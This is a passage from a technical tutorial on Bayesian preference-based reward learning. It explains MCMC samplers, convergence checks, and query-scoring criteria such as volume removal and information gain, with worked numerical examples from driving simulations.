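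| Answers | Posterior standard deviation | Acceptance rate with s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.167 | 30% |
| 80 | 0.083 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.053 | 2% |

Sadigh's simulations ran for 200 queries. By that point, this sampler would record each point about 50 times before moving to a new one, so 1,000 recorded points would contain only about 20 different weight vectors.

A smaller step makes the chain explore slowly early in the session. A step size of 0.063 suits the posterior after 200 answers, but under the uniform prior on a four-dimensional ball, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.41. A random walk with step size s covers a distance of about s√n in n steps, so the chain would need about 40 steps to move one standard deviation.

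A single step size can't suit a posterior that is much wider in one direction than in another, even if the robot retunes it after every answer. If the answers have determined one combination of weights to within 0.05 but left another uncertain by 0.4, the step must be near 0.05 to avoid constant rejections. The sampler then needs about (0.4/0.05)² = 64 steps to cross the wide direction. Such uneven posteriors are common because real trajectories tend to vary some features together.

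### Adaptive Metropolis

Haario, Saksman and Tamminen (2001), in *An adaptive Metropolis algorithm*, solve both problems by learning the proposal from the chain itself. After an initial period with a fixed covariance, the sampler draws step n from a Gaussian distribution centred on the current point with covariance:

Cₙ = (2.4²/d) × [covariance of w₀, …, wₙ₋₁ + εI]

Here I is the identity matrix, and the small constant ε keeps the proposals from collapsing onto a line or plane. The learned covariance sets the size and orientation of the steps. For two weights, the factor 2.4²/d is 2.88. If the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.30 along one direction and 0.05 across it, the proposals have standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.085, respectively. For the car's four weights, the proposals have 1.2 times the posterior's standard deviation in each direction.

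The sampler doesn't need to store the whole history. If m and S are the mean and covariance of the first n points and δ = wₙ₊₁ − m, the update is:

new mean = m + δ/(n + 1)
new covariance = S × (n − 1)/n + δδᵀ/(n + 1)

This takes about d² operations, or 16 for four weights, far fewer than the evaluation of the log posterior needs after many answers.

The factor 2.4²/d comes from work on Gaussian targets and is meant to multiply the target's covariance. *Source code for GPy.inference.mcmc.samplers* (Dai, 2014) scales proposals by 2.4/√d, the same rule for standard deviations, but uses the identity matrix unless the caller supplies a covariance. That default suits parameters with a spread near 1. On a four-dimensional unit ball, before any queries are answered, it makes the steps so long that the sampler would accept only about 4% of them. With the ball's true covariance, I/6, it would accept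 about a third.

If a chain adapts to its own history, its next step depends on all earlier points, so it is no longer a Markov chain and the usual convergence theory doesn't apply. Haario and colleagues prove that their algorithm still has the correct long-run behaviour. Their proof assumes a bounded density on a bounded region, which a posterior on the unit ball satisfies. Many programmers avoid the issue by adapting the covariance only during burn-in.

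Alternatively, the robot can compute the covariance from the samples it drew for the previous question and keep it fixed throughout the new chain. The proposals are then slightly too wide, since the latest answer has usually narrowed the posterior, but the chain is an ordinary Metropolis chain from its first step.

*Robust Adaptive Metropolis Algorithm with Coerced Acceptance Rate* (Vihola, 2010) presents a sampler that adapts to the shape of the target while steering the acceptance rate toward a desired value, with no more computation than the original method. After each proposal, the sampler stretches the proposal distribution in the direction of that proposal if the acceptance probability was above the desired rate, and shrinks it in that direction if the probability was below. This could help when the posterior is concentrated near the edge of the ball, where a rule derived for Gaussian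 targets may produce steps that are too long.

### Hit-and-run

Hit-and-run sampling has no step size. Each iteration picks a random direction, finds the line segment through the current point that stays inside the allowed region, and draws the next point from the target density along that segment.

In the two-weight example, suppose that the chain is at w = (−0.3, −0.6) and the random direction is v = (0.6, −0.8). Points on the line have the form w + λv. Solving ‖w + λv‖ = 1 gives:

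λ = −w · v ± √((w · v)² + 1 − ‖w‖²) = −0.3 ± 0.8

The segment therefore runs from λ = −1.1 to λ = 0.5. If the driver never made mistakes, the two answers would also require w · φ₁ > 0 and w · φ₂ > 0. This would shorten the segment to −0.167 < λ < 0.115, and the sampler would draw λ uniformly from it. Under the logistic answer model, the whole segment stays possible, and the sampler draws λ from a one-dimensional density proportional to the posterior. That density has a single peak because the posterior is log-concave, so standard methods such as slice sampling can sample from it easily. Computing w · φᵢ and v · φᵢ once for each answer reduces the work of evaluating each further point on the line from t·d operations to t.

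The version that assumes perfect answers is a standard tool in active learning of halfspaces, where a program learns a linear classifier by choosing which examples a person should label. Di Palma, Diao and Liu, in *A Factorized Version Space Algorithm for "Human-In-the-Loop" Data Exploration*, apply it to searching large databases. Their allowed region is the set of weight vectors in the unit ball that classify every labelled example correctly, and each new label cuts off part of it. Preference learning with perfect answers has the same geometry, with feature differences in place of the examples.

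Hit-and-run also slows down when the region is much longer in one direction than in others, because most random directions then give only short segments. Di Palma and colleagues fix this by rounding the region. They find a linear transformation that makes it about equally wide in every direction, sample from the transformed region, and map the samples back. Adaptive Metropolis does something similar by stretching its proposals to match the covariance.

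They tested the change on a sample of 1.9 million records from an astronomical survey, using 11 searches that involved two to seven attributes. On all 11, the version with rounding was significantly more accurate than ALuMA, an earlier halfspace learner that uses hit-and-run without rounding. They attribute the gain to the rounding, which suggests that poor sampling leads to poor questions as well as wasted computing time.

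For a robot that uses a logistic model of people's answers, hit-and-run is attractive mainly because it needs no tuning and never proposes a point outside the ball. Its disadvantage is the extra computation needed to sample along each line. If answers were perfect, this would take a single uniform draw, but a noisy answer model requires several density evaluations per iteration, whereas Metropolis needs at most one.

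### Samplers that use gradients

Langevin and Hamiltonian samplers use the gradient of the log posterior to propose better moves. For logistic answers the gradient is simple:

∇ℓ(w) = I₁φ₁(1 − P₁) + … + Iₜφₜ(1 − Pₜ)

Pᵢ is the probability of the person's actual answer to question i under weights w. Answers that are unlikely under the current weights therefore affect the gradient most. Computing the gradient takes about as long as computing ℓ(w), since both need the same products w · φᵢ.

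A Langevin sampler adds a push along the gradient to the random step:

w′ = w + (h/2)∇ℓ(w) + √h × (a standard Gaussian vector)

The Metropolis-adjusted version then accepts or rejects w′, correcting for the forward and backward steps no longer being equally likely. In the two-weight example, the gradient at (−0.3, −0.6) is (−0.154, −0.537). With h = 0.04, the gradient shifts the proposal by (−0.003, −0.011), while the random part has a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction. The gradient makes almost no difference here, but it becomes useful with many weights, where a random step is very unlikely to point in a good direction.

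A Hamiltonian sampler treats w as the position of a moving particle. It gives the particle a random momentum, simulates its path over the log posterior for several steps, then accepts or rejects the endpoint. The sampler can travel far without a low acceptance rate if the simulation nearly conserves energy. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas compare two ways to simulate the motion, forward Euler and leapfrog. The simple forward Euler method quickly drifts from the correct energy, so Hamiltonian samplers use leapfrog.

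Both samplers have trouble at the edge of the ball, where the log posterior drops to −∞ but the gradient just inside does not reflect this drop. When a person answers consistently, the gradient often points outward, because longer weight vectors make consistent answers more probable. A Hamiltonian path that ends outside the ball wastes all the gradients computed along it, while a random-walk Metropolis proposal that lands outside wastes only one length check.

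One remedy is to reflect the path off the surface, which complicates the code. Another is to sample an unrestricted vector z and set w = z / √(1 + ‖z‖²), which always lies inside the ball. This change of variables multiplies the density by (1 + ‖z‖²)^(−(d+2)/2), so a uniform prior on the ball becomes, up to scale, a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Its tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite, and Hamiltonian samplers explore heavy tails slowly.

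A third option is to replace the ball with a Gaussian prior of variance 1/(d + 2) per weight, which matches the spread of the uniform ball. The posterior remains log-concave and has no boundary. This changes the prior, but the ball's radius was mostly a convention, so it may be the easiest solution. With four to eight weights, though, adaptive Metropolis is usually fast enough without gradients.

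### The cost of a fresh chain

A sampler that discards B points as burn-in and then keeps every k-th point until it has M samples takes B + kM steps. Each Metropolis step inside the ball computes w · φᵢ for all t answers, which takes t·d multiplications, plus t exponentials and logarithms. The cost per query is therefore roughly:

(B + k × M) × t × d

With B = 2,000, k = 10, M = 1,000, 20 answers and four features, the chain needs 12,000 × 20 × 4 = 960,000 multiplications, which compiled code does in a few milliseconds. The number of multiplications is proportional to the number of answers, so the same chain needs 3.84 million after 80 answers.

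A session of T answers, with a new chain run after each, needs (B + kM) × d × T(T + 1)/2 multiplications in total. Twenty answers need about 10 million multiplications, and 200 answers need about 965 million, or 96 times as many. People rarely answer that many questions, but researchers who simulate hundreds of users have to run the chains for each one.

By the same formula, a warm start that cuts the burn-in from 2,000 to 200 steps reduces the total number of steps by only 15%, because thinning takes up most of the chain. A proposal that halves the correlation time allows k = 5 and reduces the total by 42%. Starting a new chain for every sample takes far more steps. According to Di Palma and colleagues, ALuMA takes thousands of steps to draw one weight vector and repeats this for 1,000 vectors. At 2,000 steps each, that makes two million steps per question, about 170 times as many as in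 the example.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) says that rerunning adaptive Metropolis for every query causes delay, as does the optimisation that builds the query. Asking several queries between updates means running fewer chains, but the later queries in a batch can't be chosen using the answers to the earlier ones.

Each step takes much more computation when the reward is a neural network, because each proposal changes all of the network's outputs. The network also has far too many weights for a random walk. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) say that earlier researchers kept to low-dimensional rewards, such as linear ones, because they needed to sample. They replace the chain with a Gaussian approximation in a small subspace of the network's weights and update it using only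 the latest answer, so the computation per update doesn't grow with the number of earlier answers.

### Convergence checks

Several tests can show that a chain hasn't run long enough, though none can prove that it has. The simplest is a trace plot, a graph of one weight against the step number. A good trace looks like dense noise around a constant level. Long flat stretches mean that the sampler rejects most proposals, and a smooth, slowly wandering line means that the steps are too small. An initial trend that levels off shows how much burn-in the chain needs.

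A robot can't inspect plots between questions, so it needs numbers. The most common is R-hat, which compares several chains with different starting points. Let W be the average variance within a chain, V the variance of the chain means and n the number of points per chain:

R-hat = √((n − 1)/n + V/W)

If all the chains have explored the same distribution thoroughly, V is much smaller than W and R-hat is close to 1. Suppose four chains of 250 points give average weights on closeness to other cars of −0.52, −0.55, −0.49 and −0.60, with a variance of 0.03 within each chain. The variance of the four means is 0.0022, so R-hat = √(0.996 + 0.073) = 1.034. An older rule of thumb is that R-hat should be below 1.1, and a newer one lowers the limit to 1.01.

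The stricter rule correctly rejects these chains. If the 250 points in each chain were independent, the variance of the chain means would be about 0.03/250 = 0.00012. The actual variance is 18 times larger, which suggests that each chain is equivalent to only about 14 independent draws, and all four together to about 55. Four means give only a rough estimate of this effective sample size (ESS), so software normally calculates it from the correlations within the chains as well as from the means. Splitting each chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains also reveals any slow drift that all the chains share.

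R-hat works only if the starting points are far apart. If every chain starts at the previous round's estimate, they can all agree because none has moved far. Drawing the starting points from the prior avoids this but requires a longer burn-in. A single-peaked posterior has no second peak to miss, so the main danger is slow movement within the peak, and occasional checks with widely spread starting points may be enough. Running four chains instead of one, each with 2,000 steps of burn-in, raises the total in the earlier example from 12,000 to 18,000 steps.

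The robot should also check the chain ESS of the quantity it will use, because chain ESS can differ between the weights and functions of them. A chain may estimate the average weight well but the probability of an answer badly. For a candidate question, the robot can calculate P(A | Q, w) at every recorded point and find the chain ESS of that sequence. A chain ESS of 250 gives a standard error of at most 0.5/√250, or 0.032, which is twice the limit for 1,000 independent samples.

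### The sampler in APReL

The Python library APReL implements its sampler in the class SamplingBasedBelief. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) describes the sampled posterior as a widely used model but doesn't give the sampler's burn-in, thinning interval or number of samples. APReL's *Example* passes the class only the answer model, an empty list of data and a dictionary of parameters, so the sampler runs with the library's default settings, which the example doesn't list. The package index, Stanford ILIAD's *aprel package* (2021), has separate modules for belief models and sampling utilities. Anyone publishing results from APReL should report the sampler values from the version they installed, since two experiments with the same answer model can differ in how well their chains explored the posterior.

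The example teaches a simulated car to climb a hill from ten comparisons. Its three features are the lowest position, the highest position and the average speed. The code subtracts each feature's mean, which doesn't change the feature difference, and divides by its standard deviation, which puts the features on similar scales. Similar scales can help the sampler because they make the posterior less likely to be much wider for some weights than for others.

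After the ten answers, the program prints the estimated weights (−0.285, 0.729, 0.622). This vector has length 1, but the average of samples that point in different directions is always shorter than the longest of them, so the library must rescale the average before returning it. Rescaling doesn't affect how the robot ranks trajectories, but it hides whether the samples agree about the direction, because samples that disagree have a short average.

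## Scoring candidate queries from the samples

Once the robot has samples from the posterior, it can estimate how useful a question would be before asking it. For each sample wᵢ, it needs only the importance weight Wᵢ and the answer probability P(q | Q, wᵢ). If the M samples come directly from a Markov chain, Wᵢ = 1/M.

The weighted average of the answer probabilities is the robot's prediction of the answer:

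p̄_q = W₁ P(q | Q, w₁) + … + W_M P(q | Q, w_M)

Volume removal depends only on this prediction. Information gain also depends on how sure each sampled person would be of their own answer.

### Volume removal

Volume removal measures how much probability an answer removes before Bayes' rule rescales the posterior. After answer q, sample i keeps Wᵢ P(q | Q, wᵢ), so the total left is p̄_q and the answer has removed 1 − p̄_q. The robot expects answer q with probability p̄_q, so the expected removal is:

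VR(Q) = Σ_q p̄_q (1 − p̄_q) = 1 − Σ_q p̄_q²

With equal importance weights, p̄_q is the plain average of the samples' probabilities. For two trajectories, the score simplifies to 2 p̄_A p̄_B, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both answers have equal average probability.

Sadigh uses a slightly different score, the smaller of the two possible removals, min(1 − p̄_A, 1 − p̄_B). As long as p̄_A and p̄_B add up to 1, both scores rise as p̄_A approaches 0.5, so they rank questions in the same order.

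Choosing the question whose predicted answer is closest to 50/50 works well for people who never make mistakes. Each sample then predicts one answer with certainty, and the best question rules out half of the posterior probability, whichever answer the person gives. When answers are noisy, a 50% prediction can mean either that the samples differ on which trajectory is better or that every sample predicts the person would be guessing.

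### Information gain

Information gain is the mutual information between the answer and the reward weights, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights from learning the answer. Uncertainty here means entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome.

Before the answer, the entropy of the weighted samples is −Σᵢ Wᵢ log₂ Wᵢ. Answer q changes each importance weight to Wᵢ P(q | Q, wᵢ) / p̄_q. Subtracting the expected entropy after the answer from the entropy before it cancels the terms in log₂ Wᵢ and leaves:

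IG(Q) = Σ_q Σᵢ Wᵢ P(q | Q, wᵢ) log₂ [P(q | Q, wᵢ) / p̄_q]

Splitting the logarithm gives a form that is easier to interpret:

IG(Q) = H(p̄) − Σᵢ Wᵢ H(P(· | Q, wᵢ))

The term H(p̄) is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The sum is the uncertainty of the person answering, averaged over the sampled reward functions. With equal importance weights, it is the mean of the M entropies. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict. With K trajectories to choose from, the gain can't exceed log₂ K bits.

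*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proposed this score as a replacement for volume removal. Its example is a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. With volume removal, it would offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. This splits the range in half, but nobody could tell the two movements apart.

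### A worked example

This example uses four samples with equal importance weights and two candidate queries. For the tied query, every sample assigns answer A a probability of 0.5. For the divisive query, the samples assign answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05.

The average is 0.5 in both cases, so both queries have a volume removal of 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Information gain separates them:

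- For the tied query, the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit and so is the person's. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.
- For the divisive query, the robot's uncertainty is still 1 bit. Each sample's entropy is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.286 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits.

Now suppose that earlier answers have changed the importance weights to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. For the divisive query, the robot now predicts answer A with probability:

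p̄_A = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.77

The question scores lower because the robot can already predict the answer fairly well. Volume removal falls to 1 − (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.354. The robot's uncertainty about the answer falls to 0.778 bits, while each sample's entropy stays at 0.286 bits, so the information gain is 0.492 bits.

The braking-or-overtaking question from the first section, where p̄_A was 0.478, lies between the tied and divisive queries. Its volume removal is 0.499, almost the maximum, but its information gain is only 0.35 bits because the third and fourth samples represent drivers who would often choose the trajectory they like less.

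After answer A, asking the same question again would still have a gain of 0.31 bits, because the answer model treats the second answer as an independent measurement. A real person would probably repeat the first answer, so it makes sense to remove questions from the list once the robot has asked them.

### Identical trajectories

Volume removal has a more serious flaw than its tolerance of hard questions. Under the logistic model, a query that shows the same trajectory K times gets the highest possible score:

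1. The predicted probabilities p̄_q of the K answers add up to 1.
2. Therefore Σ_q (p̄_q − 1/K)² = Σ_q p̄_q² − 1/K. The left side can't be negative, so Σ_q p̄_q² is at least 1/K and volume removal is at most 1 − 1/K.
3. If all K trajectories are identical, the model gives every answer a probability of 1/K for every w. Each p̄_q is then 1/K, and volume removal reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/K.

The information gain of the same query is 0, its lowest possible value, because the answer has the same probability under all reward weights.

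The proof in *Asking Easy Questions* reaches the same conclusion but mistakenly squares each sample's probability before averaging. Volume removal averages first and then squares. In the worked example, squaring first would give 0.095 instead of 0.5 for the divisive query, and the two queries would no longer tie.

With a linear reward, the tied query is nearly always an example of this flaw. If the samples include as many linearly independent weight vectors as there are features, w · φ is zero for all of them only if φ is zero. The two trajectories then have identical features, although they may look different. For instance, a car could overtake on the left in one and on the right in the other if no feature records the side.

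Identical trajectories are only one of many best solutions, since every question with p̄_A = 0.5 gets the same score. Before the first answer, this includes every question. The uniform prior on the ball gives w and −w the same density, and their probabilities of answer A add up to 1, so p̄_A is 0.5 whatever the trajectories are. Volume removal therefore cannot rank first questions, but information gain can, because with a symmetric prior it always increases when φ gets longer in the same direction.

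Sampling error worsens the problem. The robot's estimate of p̄_A is usually slightly above or below 0.5, which lowers the estimated volume removal. The error is largest for trajectories that differ a lot and zero for identical ones, so the robot tends to pick pairs that are nearly the same.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal worked in earlier studies because the optimiser got stuck before it found the pair of identical trajectories. The gradient supports this explanation because it is proportional to 1 − 2p̄_A, which is zero when the two answers are equally likely. An optimiser that starts from two quite different trajectories can therefore stop while they are still different.

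### The surrogate removes the flaw

The result depends on the logistic model. When a query's two trajectories are identical, φ = 0 and Sadigh's surrogate, min(1, exp(I w · φ)), equals 1 for both answers. Neither answer removes any volume, so the query gets the lowest possible score, 0.

The table compares the three scores. The surrogate score is the smaller of the two removals, following Sadigh's rule. In the last row, every feature difference in the braking question is a tenth of its original size, so the car makes only a slight move toward overtaking.

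| Query | Volume removal, logistic | Volume removal, surrogate | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Divisive, equal importance weights | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0.714 |
| Divisive, importance weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.354 | 0.189 | 0.492 |
| Braking or overtaking | 0.499 | 0.299 | 0.350 |
| Braking or overtaking, differences ten times smaller | 0.500 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

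Shrinking the differences raises the logistic score slightly, even though it makes the query almost worthless. The same change reduces the surrogate score by three quarters. Among the queries in this table with any information gain, the surrogate gives nearly the same ranking as information gain.

It therefore matters which version an experiment used. Sadigh's thesis doesn't make clear whether the surrogate also replaced the logistic curve in the query score. If it did, the optimiser would not have favoured identical trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues define volume removal with probabilities that add up to 1, and they report that no query in their experiments scores higher than two identical trajectories unless people can answer "About Equal". This implies that they tested the logistic version. The formulas don't show what the released programs computed, but anyone rerunning them can check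 by scoring two identical trajectories, which gives 0.5 with the logistic version and 0 with the surrogate.

The "About Equal" answer only partly fixes the logistic version. With the threshold δ = 1, two identical trajectories have a volume removal of 0.642, slightly below the maximum of 0.667 for three answers. The divisive query, with the same feature differences as before, scores only 0.589, so volume removal still ranks the identical pair higher. The identical pair has an information gain of 0 bits, compared with 0.76 bits for the divisive query.

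### What the greedy guarantee covers

Sadigh proves that a greedy robot, which plans only one question ahead, can't remove much less volume than the best adaptive strategy. On average, the greedy robot removes in l questions at least 1 − exp(−l/k) of the volume that the best strategy removes in k questions. The average is therefore at least 63% of that volume with the same number of questions and 95% with three times as many.

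The proof relies on adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. The volume a question is expected to remove, measured against the original total of 1, never increases as other answers come in. The theorem also assumes that people answer exactly as the logistic model predicts, that the samples represent the posterior without error, and that the optimiser always finds the best question. It doesn't cover the surrogate, because the proof relies on the two answer probabilities adding up to 1.

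Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee has little to do with learning, because the "best strategy" in the theorem may be useless. A robot that asks someone to compare a trajectory with itself 20 times removes all but a millionth of the volume and learns nothing. No other strategy can remove more on average, because the expected volume left after n two-way questions is the sum of the squared probabilities of all 2ⁿ possible sequences of answers, which is at least 1/2ⁿ.

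In their 2017 abstract, Sadigh and colleagues describe the result as a bound on the number of iterations needed to converge. The thesis contains a more careful statement, that one can't generally make strict claims about convergence. Bıyık and colleagues also acknowledge that removing volume before normalisation indicates little about how well the robot learns.

Information gain has no comparable guarantee. *Asking Easy Questions* claimed one because mutual information has diminishing returns. Returns do diminish for a fixed set of questions, but the robot chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, and a surprising answer can make the next question more valuable. The 2020 journal version says that information gain isn't adaptive submodular and drops the claim.

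An example with two types of driver shows the problem. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that a driver is cautious, and the only alternative is that they are impatient. A cautious driver would give answer A to a question with probability 0.95, and an impatient driver would give it with probability 0.05. The question has a gain of 0.30 bits. If the driver unexpectedly gives answer B, the probability that they are cautious drops to 0.32, and the same question now has a gain of 0.64 bits.

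### Sadigh's driving simulation

Sadigh tested volume removal in a simulation with two cars, one of which drove according to the reward that the robot was learning. The reward had five features: distance from the edges of the road, position in the lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. Each query showed two ways of driving in the same situation, and the other car behaved identically in both.

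The method built every query from scratch by adjusting the starting positions and the controls of both cars. Sadigh compared it with two simpler methods:

- The non-active method drew two weight vectors at random from the current distribution and showed the best trajectory for each.
- The non-synthesis method used volume removal to choose from a ready-made set of queries.

The measure of success was alignment, the cosine between the true and estimated reward weights, averaged over the samples. It starts near 0 and approaches 1 as the robot learns. Volume removal with synthesised queries produced significantly better alignment than the non-active method (t(1999) = 122.4) and the non-synthesis method (t(1999) = 35.4; both p < 0.0001).

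These t values probably overstate the strength of the evidence. Each test had 1,999 degrees of freedom, so it compared 2,000 pairs of measurements, which would fit ten runs of 200 questions. If the pairs came from such runs, most of the measurements followed one another in the same run and weren't independent.

Synthesis, or building queries from scratch, helped only because real trajectories are hard to search. In another test, the methods could pick any feature difference without having to find trajectories that produce it. Active selection still helped, but synthesis no longer did better than choosing from a set. Sadigh explains that a set can cover the five-dimensional space of feature differences fairly well, and that searching it can't get stuck in a local optimum.

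The test used an ideal simulated user, who compared trajectories by their true reward. Real people find near-ties much harder to judge, so the test was poorly suited to revealing the main weakness of volume removal.

### Volume removal against information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, the driving task, a robot that tosses an object into a basket, and a Fetch arm that reaches for a goal among obstacles. For each task, the researchers drew 100 true reward vectors at random and simulated noisy answers. They generated 500,000 candidate queries from random actions and, before each question, scored them all using 100 Metropolis–Hastings samples.

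Choosing queries by information gain led to significantly faster learning than volume removal in all four tasks, with or without the "About Equal" answer. Including that answer greatly improved volume removal, but information gain still did better. To check that the result didn't depend on the fixed list, the researchers also optimised the trajectories directly in every task except Fetch, where the search would have taken too long. Information gain again outperformed volume removal in these tests.

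The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, particularly on the early questions. Their error rate with information gain was also slightly lower than with randomly chosen queries. This supports the explanation that volume removal selects questions whose options the user values almost equally.

A further experiment tested whether "About Equal" helps by preventing wrong answers or by being informative itself. When the robot discarded these answers instead of learning from them, it did worse in the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks, and about the same in the linear system. The answers are therefore useful evidence as well as a way for users to avoid guessing. The option also helped when the robot had to learn each user's threshold δ, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 2.

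Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. Participants in each experiment saw 15 questions per method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). With those questions, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the two options apart, and this difference was significant in the driving and tossing tasks.

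At the end of the simulations, participants compared two trajectories, each optimal under the reward learned by a different method. They significantly preferred the trajectory from information gain (p < 0.05). This is the most direct evidence that the better questions also lead to better behaviour, but it comes from only 15 people, and the researchers did not run this test for the Fetch robot.

The experiments are strong evidence against the logistic version of volume removal, but weaker evidence against Sadigh's surrogate version, which penalises near-identical trajectories and might have done better.

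Information gain also has weaknesses. The robot uses its answer model to estimate how easy a question is, so if the model overestimates people's consistency, the robot will ask questions that are too hard. Bıyık and colleagues name the model's accuracy as a limitation. They also cite later research which found that questions chosen by information gain, although easy, can make people think the robot hasn't learned something it has.

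### Computing time and sampling error

Scoring a long list takes far more computation than drawing the samples. With 1,000 samples, four features and 500,000 candidates, the products w · φ alone need 2 billion multiplications, about 2,000 times as many as the 12,000-step chain in the previous section. Both scores use the same products, so information gain requires only a few extra logarithms. Sadigh avoids the list by using gradients. With the samples fixed, the score is a differentiable function of φ, which depends on the cars' starting positions and controls. An optimiser can then improve the two trajectories directly, though it may stop at a local optimum.

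Using a finite number of samples biases the estimated information gain in two opposite directions. Entropy is concave, so random errors in p̄ lower H(p̄) on average, while the mean of the samples' own entropies is unbiased. This makes the estimated gain too low by at most about 1/(2M ln 2), or 0.007 bits for 100 independent samples. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates has the opposite effect, because the samples often overestimate that candidate's gain. If the four samples in the braking example were typical of the whole posterior, 100 samples would estimate that question's gain with a standard error of 0.03 bits. Among 100 equally good questions with independent errors of that size, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.08 bits better than it is. In practice, the overestimate is smaller because all candidates are scored on the same samples, so their errors are correlated.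 The overestimate matters little when the top questions are about equally good, but it matters when the robot compares the gain with a cost. Scoring the top few candidates again with fresh samples gives a less biased estimate.

### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty, in bits, from each question's information gain and stop when the best question has a negative result. In one test, the penalty was lower for questions in which one feature differed much more than the others, since such questions may be easier to interpret. The researchers set the overall level of the penalty using 100 simulated users and tested the rule on 100 new ones. It stopped close to the point where the total gain minus the total penalty was highest. Their proof that the rule is optimal covers only fixed sequences of questions, and the two-driver example shows that the rule need not be optimal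 when the robot can react to the answers. Suppose the penalty is 0.30 bits per question. The first question has a gain of 0.298 bits, so the rule stops before asking it. But there is a 14% chance of the surprising answer B, after which the same question has a gain of 0.638 bits. Asking once, and again only after a surprise, has an expected net value of −0.002 + 0.14 × 0.338 = 0.045 bits, compared with zero for stopping. The rule is still a sensible heuristic, provided that the samples have not collapsed onto one point, which would make every estimated gain zero.

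### Scoring by behaviour

Information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, even if it makes no difference to what the robot will do. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer choose a function f(wᵢ, wⱼ) that measures how similarly two reward vectors behave, for example whether they rank a set of test trajectories in the same way. The robot then picks the question after which two random draws from the posterior are expected to be most alike. Bayes' rule lets it reweight its existing samples for each possible answer q instead of drawing new ones, which gives question Q the score Σ_q (1/p̄_q) Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢ Wⱼ P(q | Q, wᵢ) P(q | Q, wⱼ) f(wᵢ, wⱼ). The similarities don't depend on the question, so the robot computes them once per round, but with 1,000 samples it must still sum over a million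 pairs for each candidate. The test trajectories can come from the setting where the robot will eventually work, even if the questions come from another. Ellis and colleagues ran three simulations in which they learned rewards in one setting and tested them in another. These covered artificial data with 15 features, a feeding task that moved from one model of robot arm to another, and the quality of Reddit comments on two unrelated subjects. The new score beat information gain in all three, both at predicting answers in the new setting and at matching the true reward's ranking of trajectories. All the answers came from simulated people. The robot also had examples from the new setting in each test, so the method's advantage depends on the designer knowing in advance where the robot will work.

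## Reweighting samples after each answer, and why they degenerate

Instead of running a new Markov chain after each answer, one can reweight the existing samples. Statisticians call this sequential importance sampling, and they call the weighted samples particles. Its main weakness is degeneracy, and how soon that occurs depends on the questions.

### The update in logarithms

The robot draws M particles from the prior and starts a running total at 0 for each one. After every answer q to a question Q, it does the following:

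1. Add log P(q | Q, wᵢ), the log probability of the answer under particle i, to that particle's total.
2. Find the largest total and subtract it from all of them.
3. Exponentiate the results. The largest becomes 1, and the others lie between 0 and 1.
4. Divide each exponential by their sum to get the normalised importance weights Wᵢ.
5. Compute the weight ESS, 1 / (W₁² + … + W_M²).

The weight ESS is M when all M particles have equal importance weight, 1 when one particle has all the weight, and k when k particles share the weight equally and the others have none.

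Dhayalkar (2025), in *Particle Filter Made Simple*, writes the same update as a product of probabilities. Logarithms give the same result without rounding small numbers to zero. In single precision, which many programs use on graphics cards, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. If every answer has a probability of 0.05 under some particle, the product falls below that limit after 35 answers, while its logarithm is only −105. The importance weight then becomes exactly zero, and no later answer can raise it. Subtracting the largest total guarantees that the sum is at least 1, and it doesn't change the result because the same factor cancels in step 4.

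Computing the log probability as min(0, x) − log(1 + exp(−|x|)), where x = I w · φ, avoids overflow. This expression equals the logarithm of the logistic function but never exponentiates a large positive number.

In the four-sample example from the braking-or-overtaking question, the driver first prefers braking. In a second question, with φ = (0, −3.0, 0, 1.0), the driver prefers the trajectory that keeps closer to the target speed but passes slightly nearer to another car.

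| Particle | Log probability, first answer | Log probability, second answer | Total | Total minus largest | Exponential | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | −0.045 | −0.644 | −0.690 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.389 |
| w₂ | −2.224 | −0.079 | −2.303 | −1.614 | 0.199 | 0.078 |
| w₃ | −0.563 | −0.241 | −0.804 | −0.114 | 0.892 | 0.347 |
| w₄ | −1.277 | −0.153 | −1.430 | −0.740 | 0.477 | 0.186 |

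The weight ESS is 2.76 after the first answer and 3.20 after the second. It rises because the second answer favours the particles that the first made less likely. Such increases are common early on, but the ESS tends to fall over a long session.

### What each answer costs

Suppose that all importance weights are equal, and let pᵢ be the probability of the person's actual answer under particle i. The new importance weights are pᵢ divided by the sum of all the pᵢ, so:

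weight ESS = (p₁ + … + p_M)² / (p₁² + … + p_M²) = M × mean(p)² / mean(p²)

The answer therefore leaves a fraction mean(p)² / mean(p²) of the particles. The denominator equals mean(p)² plus the variance of p, so the fraction is 1 only if the answer is equally likely under every particle, and it shrinks as p varies more across the particles.

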